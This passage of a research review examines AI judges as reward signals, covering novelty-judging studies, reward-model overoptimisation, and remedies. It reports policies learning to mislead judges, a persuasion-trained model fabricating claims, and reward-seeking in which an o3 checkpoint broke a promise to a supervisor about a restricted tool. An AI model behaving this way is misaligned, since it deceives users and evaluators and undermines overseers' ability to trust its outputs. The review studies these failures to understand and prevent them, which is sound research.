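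*IdeaTaste* also found that the models were weakest at turning a direction into a concrete approach. This fits Jiang's examples of grand but vague ideas, and it is a bad sign for a judge that rates one-paragraph summaries, which barely describe the approach.

### Running the experiment

An experiment can settle whether an idea works without anyone's opinion. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects*, used existing results from NAS-Bench-201, a public table covering a whole family of small image-recognition networks. One hypothesis might be that swapping one component helps more when a second component is present. There are 1,740 such claims, and the table shows that 198 are true.

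To measure surprise, the researchers asked other language models how probable each claim was and corrected the answers for systematic errors. A set of claims then scored

$$R=\sum_h (T_h-\pi_h),$$

where $T_h$ is 1 if claim $h$ is true and 0 if it is false, and $\pi_h$ is the corrected probability. A true claim that the panel gave a 30% chance adds 0.7, a true claim at 90% adds only 0.1, and a false claim at 30% subtracts 0.3.

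Claude Sonnet 5.5 drafted 30 claims and was then told, in a separate call, to keep 10 that it believed but expected other models to doubt. Compared with asking for 10 claims directly, this raised $R$ by 1.77 per run and the share of true claims from 79% to 83%. Keeping the 10 claims most likely to be true gave no improvement. The researchers wrote down the tests before collecting the data, which rules out their having tried many comparisons and reported the best.

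This is the best evidence here that a model can pick out claims that are both true and unexpected. It covers one model on one benchmark, and the gain over the original comparison runs disappears without the ten most influential recurring claims. It's also unclear how Sonnet chose claims, since it didn't follow the instruction in any simple way. When the researchers separately asked how likely each claim was, it gave a probability of at least 55% to only 27% of the claims it kept, compared with 45% of those it rejected.

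The strongest models predicted the experiments' results well. On NAS-Bench-201, GPT-6 Astra's probabilities ranked a true claim above a false one 91% of the time, compared with 88% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 67% for the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5. The NAS-Bench-201 table has been public since 2020, so the models' training data may have included information about it.

Even when a judge could predict which claims were true, its novelty ratings didn't necessarily track truth. Before optimising anything, Yang and Shi had Opus rate 72 sets of claims. Opus gave higher novelty ratings to sets that models assigned a lower average probability (correlation −0.58), and higher quality ratings to sets with more true claims (correlation +0.53). Since improbable claims are more often false, rewarding novelty alone partly rewards false claims.

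*Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si and colleagues, January 2026) ranks fuller research ideas the same way, by running them as experiments. Running an experiment can replace a judge's opinion when it takes few enough resources and has a clear measure of success. But in those cases a designer also has a usable task reward and least needs a reward for interest.

### Reviews, citations and experiments as proxies

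All of these checks compare the judge with another proxy. Reviewers read whole papers, with results, while the judge often reads only the idea. *SoundnessBench* deals with this by having experts label some of the same proposals again without the paper. The results also depend on which ideas are compared. Jiang cites a 2024 study, involving more than 100 language researchers, in which model-written ideas were rated more novel than experts' ideas. But a computer science professor who compared 30 pairs for Sternlicht and colleagues chose the human idea every time. Those human ideas came from the top tenth of a conference, which probably explains most of the difference.

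Experts also disagree with each other. In the study of future-aligned proposals, three graduate students with reviewing experience compared each model-written proposal with one based on a published paper. All three agreed on only 5% to 12% of pairs. If they had chosen at random between the first proposal, the second and a tie, all three would have agreed 11% of the time.

Random disagreement of this kind makes a judge look worse than it is, but it can't explain the result in *TASTE*. Suppose every pair has a right answer, and two researchers each choose it 87% of the time and make independent mistakes. They would agree on 77% of pairs, as the actual researchers did. A judge that agreed with one of them on 60% of pairs would be right about 64% of the time, still far below 87%.

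Biases that a model shares with people can make it seem more accurate, which makes them harder to detect. Gangloff notes that mathematicians cite and name a result more often when its author is famous, that some theorems become central because they are easy to teach, and that many papers cite a technical lemma because they need it, not because it is interesting. A model trained on mathematicians' writing could absorb these habits. Gangloff removed theorem names, but this solves only part of the problem. *TastyBench*, an early attempt to test research taste, has a similar problem with citations. It found models poor at predicting how fast papers gather citations, but its researchers suspect that citations are a flawed proxy for taste.

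Even when experiments test whether a claim is true, the verdict depends on the criteria researchers choose. Yang and Shi counted a claim as true only if the effect was at least 2 percentage points on all three sets of images. The largest part of Sonnet's gain came from avoiding a popular claim whose effect was in the claimed direction on all three sets but fell 0.07 points short of the threshold on one. A true claim about a small family of networks also may not be useful to anyone.

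For an interest reward, the closest equivalent to running the experiment is SENSEI's MiniHack test of how fast a new policy learns after the exploration. The test doesn't depend on whether the model's judgements match anyone else's, but it only measures how useful the exploration is for the tasks the researchers chose.

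## Optimising against an AI judge

Most of the theorems and research ideas in these tests had not been adapted to the judge's preferences. Language model developers, however, train models to produce whatever a judge rates highly. When the judge is an AI model, this is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). Researchers have measured its failures more thoroughly than those of interest rewards.

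### How a judge trains a language model

In RLAIF the policy is a language model. Its state is a prompt $x$, such as a user's question, and its action is a whole answer $y$. Usually the policy writes two answers, the judge picks the better one, and developers fit a reward model to many such choices with the same preference loss that SENSEI and Motif use. Alternatively, the judge gives each answer a score, and that score is the reward. Training then looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

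$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\tau\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big],$$

where $r$ is the reward, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before this stage of training, and $\tau$ sets the strength of a penalty for moving away from it. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which averages the logarithm of how many times more probable each of the new policy's answers has become. If the new policy always gives an answer that the old one gave one time in 20, the divergence is $\log 20$, or about 3. At $\tau=0.1$ that costs 0.3, so the change is worthwhile only if it raises the reward by more than 0.3.

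Without the penalty, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the policy may drift far from its starting point and exploit the reward model's weaknesses. But the penalty doesn't distinguish real improvements from the judge's mistakes. The best policy under this objective multiplies each answer's original probability by $e^{r/\tau}$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. At $\tau=0.5$, one extra point of reward makes an answer about 7.4 times as likely relative to the others, whether the answer is better or the judge has overrated it.

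The mathematics is largely the same as for interest rewards, but some of the earlier problems disappear. A language model typically earns one reward per answer, so it can't keep collecting reward as an agent can by hovering at a chest. The arbitrary zero point is also harmless, because adding a constant to every rating raises every policy's reward by the same amount.

Interest rewards differ from RLAIF mainly in what happens after training. An interest reward can be a poor guide to the task and still lead an agent to collect experience that helps train a later policy. In RLAIF, judged quality is the final objective and users get the policy that maximised it, including any behaviour it learned from the judge's errors.

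A language model can already write decent answers when this training begins, so it makes sense to keep it close to its original behaviour. But SENSEI's agent begins with no useful skills, so a penalty for leaving its initial policy would mostly hold it back.

### The overoptimisation curve

A developer overoptimises a proxy by optimising for it so heavily that its score keeps rising while true performance stalls or falls. Later work builds on measurements from the 2022 paper *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Gao, Schulman and Hilton needed far more preference labels than they could afford to buy from people, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard and treated its scores as the truth. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then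 optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

One way to optimise is best-of-$n$ selection, in which the language model writes $n$ answers and the proxy picks its favourite. This moves the policy a divergence of $\log n-(n-1)/n$ from its starting point. With $d$ as the square root of the divergence, the gold score followed

$$R(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d).$$

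The coefficient $\alpha$ sets how fast the true reward rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how quickly further optimisation reduces the gain. The true reward peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero at twice that distance. The table shows the values for $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.1$.

| Distance $d$ | Divergence $d^2$ | Answers per prompt needed for best-of-$n$ | True reward |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
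| 1 | 1 | 6 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 4 | 147 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 9 | 22,000 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 25 | 200 billion | 2.5 |
| 8 | 64 | $1.7\times10^{28}$ | 1.6 |
| 10 | 100 | $7\times10^{43}$ | 0 |

The true reward rises to a maximum of 2.5, then falls back to its starting value at a distance of 10. Distances of 2 and 8 give the same true reward, but the proxy's score would be much higher at 8, so a developer who watched only the proxy would prefer 8.

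These coefficients are invented, and they put the decline too far out for anyone to reach by best-of-$n$ selection. The real experiments stopped at 60,000 answers per prompt, a distance of about 3.2. The researchers chose the formula using data on up to 1,000 answers and then correctly predicted the results for larger numbers, which is better evidence for the formula than fitting it afterwards.

Reinforcement learning can move a model much further from its starting point than best-of-$n$ can. The gold score under reinforcement learning followed $d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$, with different coefficients. This function falls back to zero at about 2.7 times the distance at which it peaks. Reinforcement learning also diverges far more than best-of-$n$ for the same improvement, so a safe distance for one method is a poor guide to a safe distance for the other.

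Larger proxy models had a smaller $\beta$. More labels also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger policy gained less from training because it started out better, but its true reward peaked at almost the same distance as the smaller policy's. The researchers tried only two policy sizes.

Independent, normally distributed noise in the proxy would make true reward rise more slowly but would not make it fall. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the decline mainly to extremal failure, in which optimisation produces answers unlike any the proxy was trained on.

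Some newer methods leave out the reward model and adjust the policy directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, but they still overoptimise. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for overoptimisation in reinforcement learning also fitted these methods, using GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold score. Correcting for the length of answers didn't fix the overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

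### How much optimisation the labels can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of the number of labels. In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed one. If $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the divergence that the developer allows, the best attainable gain in true reward grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\;K\}}.$$

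In this argument, training amounts to picking a good answer from a large pool of answers whose true rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, and the labels carry no information about any others. The best of $2M$ answers is, on average, at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log 2M}$ above the mean, so no method can gain more than that from the labels. (The full version counts only the answers relevant to the current prompt.) Separately, a policy that stays within a divergence of $K$ can gain at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. The lower of the two limits applies.

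To test the dependence on $M$, the researchers used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000, then measured the highest gold score each proxy could reach on 128 new prompts, with 8,192 candidate answers per prompt. For the smallest proxy, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in this score, while $\sqrt{M}$ explained 80.3% and $M$ itself 57.1%.

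Plain $\log M$ explained 99.0%, however, and it did slightly better than $\sqrt{\log M}$ for that proxy when the researchers added noise that changed a third of the labels. Without noise, the square root did better for the two larger proxies. The evidence that returns diminish steeply is therefore very good, but the exact formula is less certain.

Increasing the number of comparisons 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40%. The law also implies that the allowed divergence should grow in step with $\log M$, so doubling the labels justifies only about 0.7 more divergence. A developer who buys ten times the data and then trains ten times as far would far exceed the allowed divergence.

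Aouad and colleagues describe the best result a developer could get, but they don't describe how far a policy falls after passing that point, so the older curve is still useful for that. They also selected or reweighted finished answers instead of training a policy, and they leave tests with human preferences to future work.

### The gold model as an oracle

In these studies, a gold reward model serves the same purpose as the hand-built oracle in SENSEI. It defines what counts as right, so researchers can measure how far a proxy departs from it. The gold model is also a stand-in, so the experiments can't detect a second source of overoptimisation that Gao and colleagues acknowledge, the mismatch between the labels and what people actually intend.

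A gold model is a weaker standard than SENSEI's oracle in one respect. Misleading pictures can't fool the oracle, but a gold model reads the same text as the proxy, so the same text may fool both.

That happened in an experiment at Meta and Yale, reported in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers used the open model gpt-oss-120b as their gold judge and trained smaller judges on its scores, which ranged from 0 to 9. Some of the smaller judges gave a score at once, while others reasoned first. The researchers then trained three language models against these smaller judges.

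Most policies trained against judges that didn't reason eventually earned the maximum score of 9 from them, while the gold judge's scores for those policies rose and then fell. Larger judges, up to 14 billion parameters, raised the peak and delayed the decline but never prevented it.

The policy trained from Llama 3.1 with reasoning judges learned a systematic way of misleading judges without doing what the user asked. The gold judge's scores had kept rising along with the reasoning judges' scores, so the problem seemed solved until the researchers read the answers. All 100 answers they inspected used this strategy. It also worked on GPT-4.1, which was not used in training. On a creative-writing benchmark judged by GPT-4.1, this 8-billion-parameter model beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time and ranked above Gemini 2.5.

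This was a success according to the gold judge's scores. People found otherwise only by reading the answers, so a study that reported only those scores would have recommended reasoning judges without reservation.

The experiment also shows that a judge's accuracy on fixed examples predicts little about how well it works in training. Two of the reasoning judges scored 85.9 and 86.0 for agreement with the gold judge, where 100 is perfect agreement, but only the first had learned from the gold judge's written reasoning. Policies trained on the first judge won very high gold scores, while those trained on the second overoptimised in the usual way. A judge without reasoning scored 89.7 when given written grading criteria, and its policies also overoptimised.

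A hidden measure computed from an environment's rules, as in Çağatan and Zhao's grid worlds, avoids the problem with gold models, but nobody can compute an essay's true quality that way.

### Policies that learn what a grader rewards

A policy can satisfy a judge while failing the user, even without an elaborate trick. On problems with one right answer, a judge that reads a finished solution may reward how plausible it looks. Its approval rate can then rise during training while the share of correct solutions stays the same.

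Something similar happened in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), where researchers rewarded small language models for shifting the beliefs of a second model, the receiver. With a stubborn receiver, training a 4-billion-parameter model raised the measured shift from 0.49 to 0.86. In one set of test cases, fabricated claims rose from about one per game to more than six after 100 training steps. False information was more common with the stubborn receiver than with a neutral one. Making a judge harder to please may therefore encourage worse behaviour if lying is the easiest way to meet the higher standard.

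These policies might just have acquired habits that happened to earn reward. Alternatively, a model might form beliefs about what its grader rewards and act on them. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, call this reward-seeking. The grader may be a reward model, an evaluation or a monitor, so the idea isn't specific to AI judges. In their example, a model is asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt describes a grader that rewards even ones. The model reasons that it should give an even number, and answers 4.

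A model can act on such beliefs without writing them down, so the researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, developed a way to change the beliefs and observe the effect. They fine-tune two copies of a model on invented papers, news articles and textbooks. For the first copy, the documents imply that the grader prefers some feature $f$, such as a particular way of writing a loop in code, while another authority, such as the user, prefers the opposite. For the second copy, the preferences are the other way round. The measure is

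$$\text{grader gap}=\text{rate}_f(G_f,D_{\neg f})-\text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f},D_f),$$

where $\text{rate}_f$ is how often the feature appears, $G$ is the grader's preference and $D$ is the other authority's. If the first copy uses the feature 70% of the time and the second 20%, the gap is 50 points in the grader's favour. Setting the two authorities against each other matters, because a model that learned only about the grader's preference might infer that the user shares it.

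The researchers applied the method to several checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3. The grader gap trended upwards during reinforcement learning, while gaps between other pairs of authorities stayed small. The effect also appeared in a test of honesty, where the model must promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then can't finish the task without it. The model's beliefs about what the grader rewarded had much more influence on whether it kept its promise at a late checkpoint than at an early one.

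To check their method, Højmark and colleagues measured a version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to exploit its rewards. On one coding feature the gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model, which supports the method. However, the o3 checkpoints came from a run focused on capabilities, before any safety training, so the size of the effect in released models is unclear.

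Reward-seeking would make a judge's errors harder to correct. A habit that suits one judge stops earning reward when developers replace that judge, but a reward-seeking policy could change its behaviour as soon as it learned what the new judge rewarded. It could pass a safety evaluation in the same way. SENSEI's agent, which processes images and has no information about GPT-4, is much less likely to be reward-seeking than a language model that has read about how developers train language models.

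### Training on judged novelty

Several groups have trained language models on rewards for novel or creative work, the closest this research comes to an interest reward. The most informative experiment is *TIGER*, by Gu, Lin and colleagues (November 2026). Three language models and two doctoral researchers each rated 2,000 research ideas. The language models scored novelty twice, with and without access to related papers, and also scored qualities such as significance and feasibility. For each rater, the team fitted a reward model and trained a small language model to write ideas that the reward model would score highly.

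They expected the policy to exploit this reward, so they added two safeguards. Another model rewrites each idea in neutral language before the reward model scores it. A separate quality judge deducts up to one point for each of five weaknesses, including repackaging existing work.

GPT-5.6 Terra, the model whose ratings the reward imitated, compared ideas from the policy trained without the quality judge with ideas from the full system. The policy won only 7 of 76 comparisons, while the untrained model won 16 of 76 against the full system. This suggests, though only indirectly, that maximising an approximation of Terra's ratings made the ideas worse by Terra's own standard.

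The evidence that people like the full system's ideas is weaker. The two doctoral researchers preferred their own policies' ideas to GPT-4.1's in 36 of 60 pairs. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in six.

In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a judge to predict which of two papers had more citations, then rewarded a policy for ideas that the judge predicted would have more impact. Three other language models chose the larger trained policy's ideas over the original model's in 81.5% of cases. But when the reward came from a judge that hadn't been trained on citations, the figure was still 73%. Much of the improvement may therefore come from learning to produce what language models rate highly in general, and nobody tested this by carrying out any of the ideas.

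In *Debate as Reward*, Salimi, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2026) use a judge that compares each idea with the abstract of an accepted paper on the same question and rewards a match. They chose this comparison because models detect similarity more reliably than novelty. The policy still exploited the judge, for example with ideas that were too long or too vague, or that led the judge to supply the missing substance. To counter this, the researchers tried more than fifty prompting strategies for the judge. Even a judge that nobody could exploit would reward rediscovering what reviewers accepted and give no reward for a truly original idea.

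*Probing Scientific General Intelligence of LLMs with Scientist-Aligned Workflows* (2025) calculates novelty without a judge, by measuring how much an idea differs from retrieved papers. This returns to a hand-written measure, with the familiar drawback that nonsense can also score as novel because it is unlike the literature.

In two studies of creative writing, the reward partly matches human opinion. The reward model in *Rewarding Creativity* (2026) agrees with people's judgements of creativity 68% of the time, and the reward in *Training Emergent Joint Associations* (2025) has a correlation of 0.78 with human ratings. These figures are useful, but optimisation pushes a policy towards outputs where the reward and human opinion disagree. No experiment appears to have tracked judged novelty alongside an independent measure of novelty during training, which would be needed to plot an overoptimisation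 curve for novelty.

### Which remedies work

Distance penalties have had disappointing results. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a stronger penalty stopped the policy sooner but didn't improve the true reward at any given distance, though the researchers warn that this finding may depend on their settings. Liu and colleagues also found that a penalty couldn't prevent overoptimisation against judges that didn't reason.

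If the penalty mostly acts as a way of stopping early, developers could stop early instead of using it. The peak is fairly flat, so they needn't find it exactly. In the worked example, stopping at a distance of 4 or 6 instead of 5 loses only 4% of the gain. But they need some measure of true performance to know that the peak has passed. A gold judge isn't always good enough, since following its scores in Liu and colleagues' experiment would have meant training to the end. A modest number of human ratings, collected regularly during training, would be a better guide.

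Adding judges has worked better, but it helps less when the judges share weaknesses. If three judges each approve a bad answer 20% of the time, all three will approve it 0.8% of the time if they err independently, but 20% of the time if they share the same weakness. Judges trained on similar text are likely to share weaknesses, as happened with the trick that carried over to GPT-4.1. *TIGER*'s quality judge probably helped so much because it looked for specific faults instead of repeating the same assessment.

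Salimi and colleagues made their AI judge more accurate by using a panel that debated each idea. On 177 examples labelled by experts, a single judge was right about 85% of the ideas it rewarded, while a panel of two analysts and an evaluator was right about all of them. However, the researchers had refined the panel on those same examples. Even if it rewarded 60 ideas from new examples without a mistake, its true error rate could still be nearly 5%, and reinforcement learning would train the model to exploit whatever errors remained.

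Fresh labels address the cause more directly, because the judge rates the kind of answer the policy now produces. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues calculate that covering the same distance $d$ in $k$ rounds, with a new reward model for each, adds $\beta d\log k$ to the true reward. By this formula, four rounds would let the policy go four times as far before the true reward peaks, and the gain at the peak would be four times as large. This assumes the coefficients stay the same in every round, which the researchers didn't test, and they expect the formula to fail for very short rounds.

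New labels from the same AI judge can correct a reward model that doesn't match the judge, much as relabelling seemed to help SENSEI in *Pokémon Red*. But they can't correct the judge's bias, which every round of labelling would reproduce. To correct that bias, developers need human feedback, as Zhang and colleagues proposed for OMNI, or a check that doesn't depend on opinion.

Checks against verifiable results are the most dependable remedy where they exist. A program that tests code or compares a final answer with the correct one isn't swayed by how persuasive the answer is. It can still miss many flaws. For example, Wang and colleagues point out that a checker that tests only the final answer gives a lucky guess the same reward as sound reasoning. Developers can also keep the check out of training and use it only as an audit, so that the policy isn't rewarded for exploiting it.

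When a problem has a right answer but no checker is available, the judge can work out its own solution before reading the policy's. This makes a plausible mistake much easier to catch, provided the judge can solve the problem. A judge of novelty has no right answer to work out in advance. An experiment can establish whether a new idea is true, and a search can find similar earlier work, but whether the idea was interesting enough to pursue is a matter of opinion.
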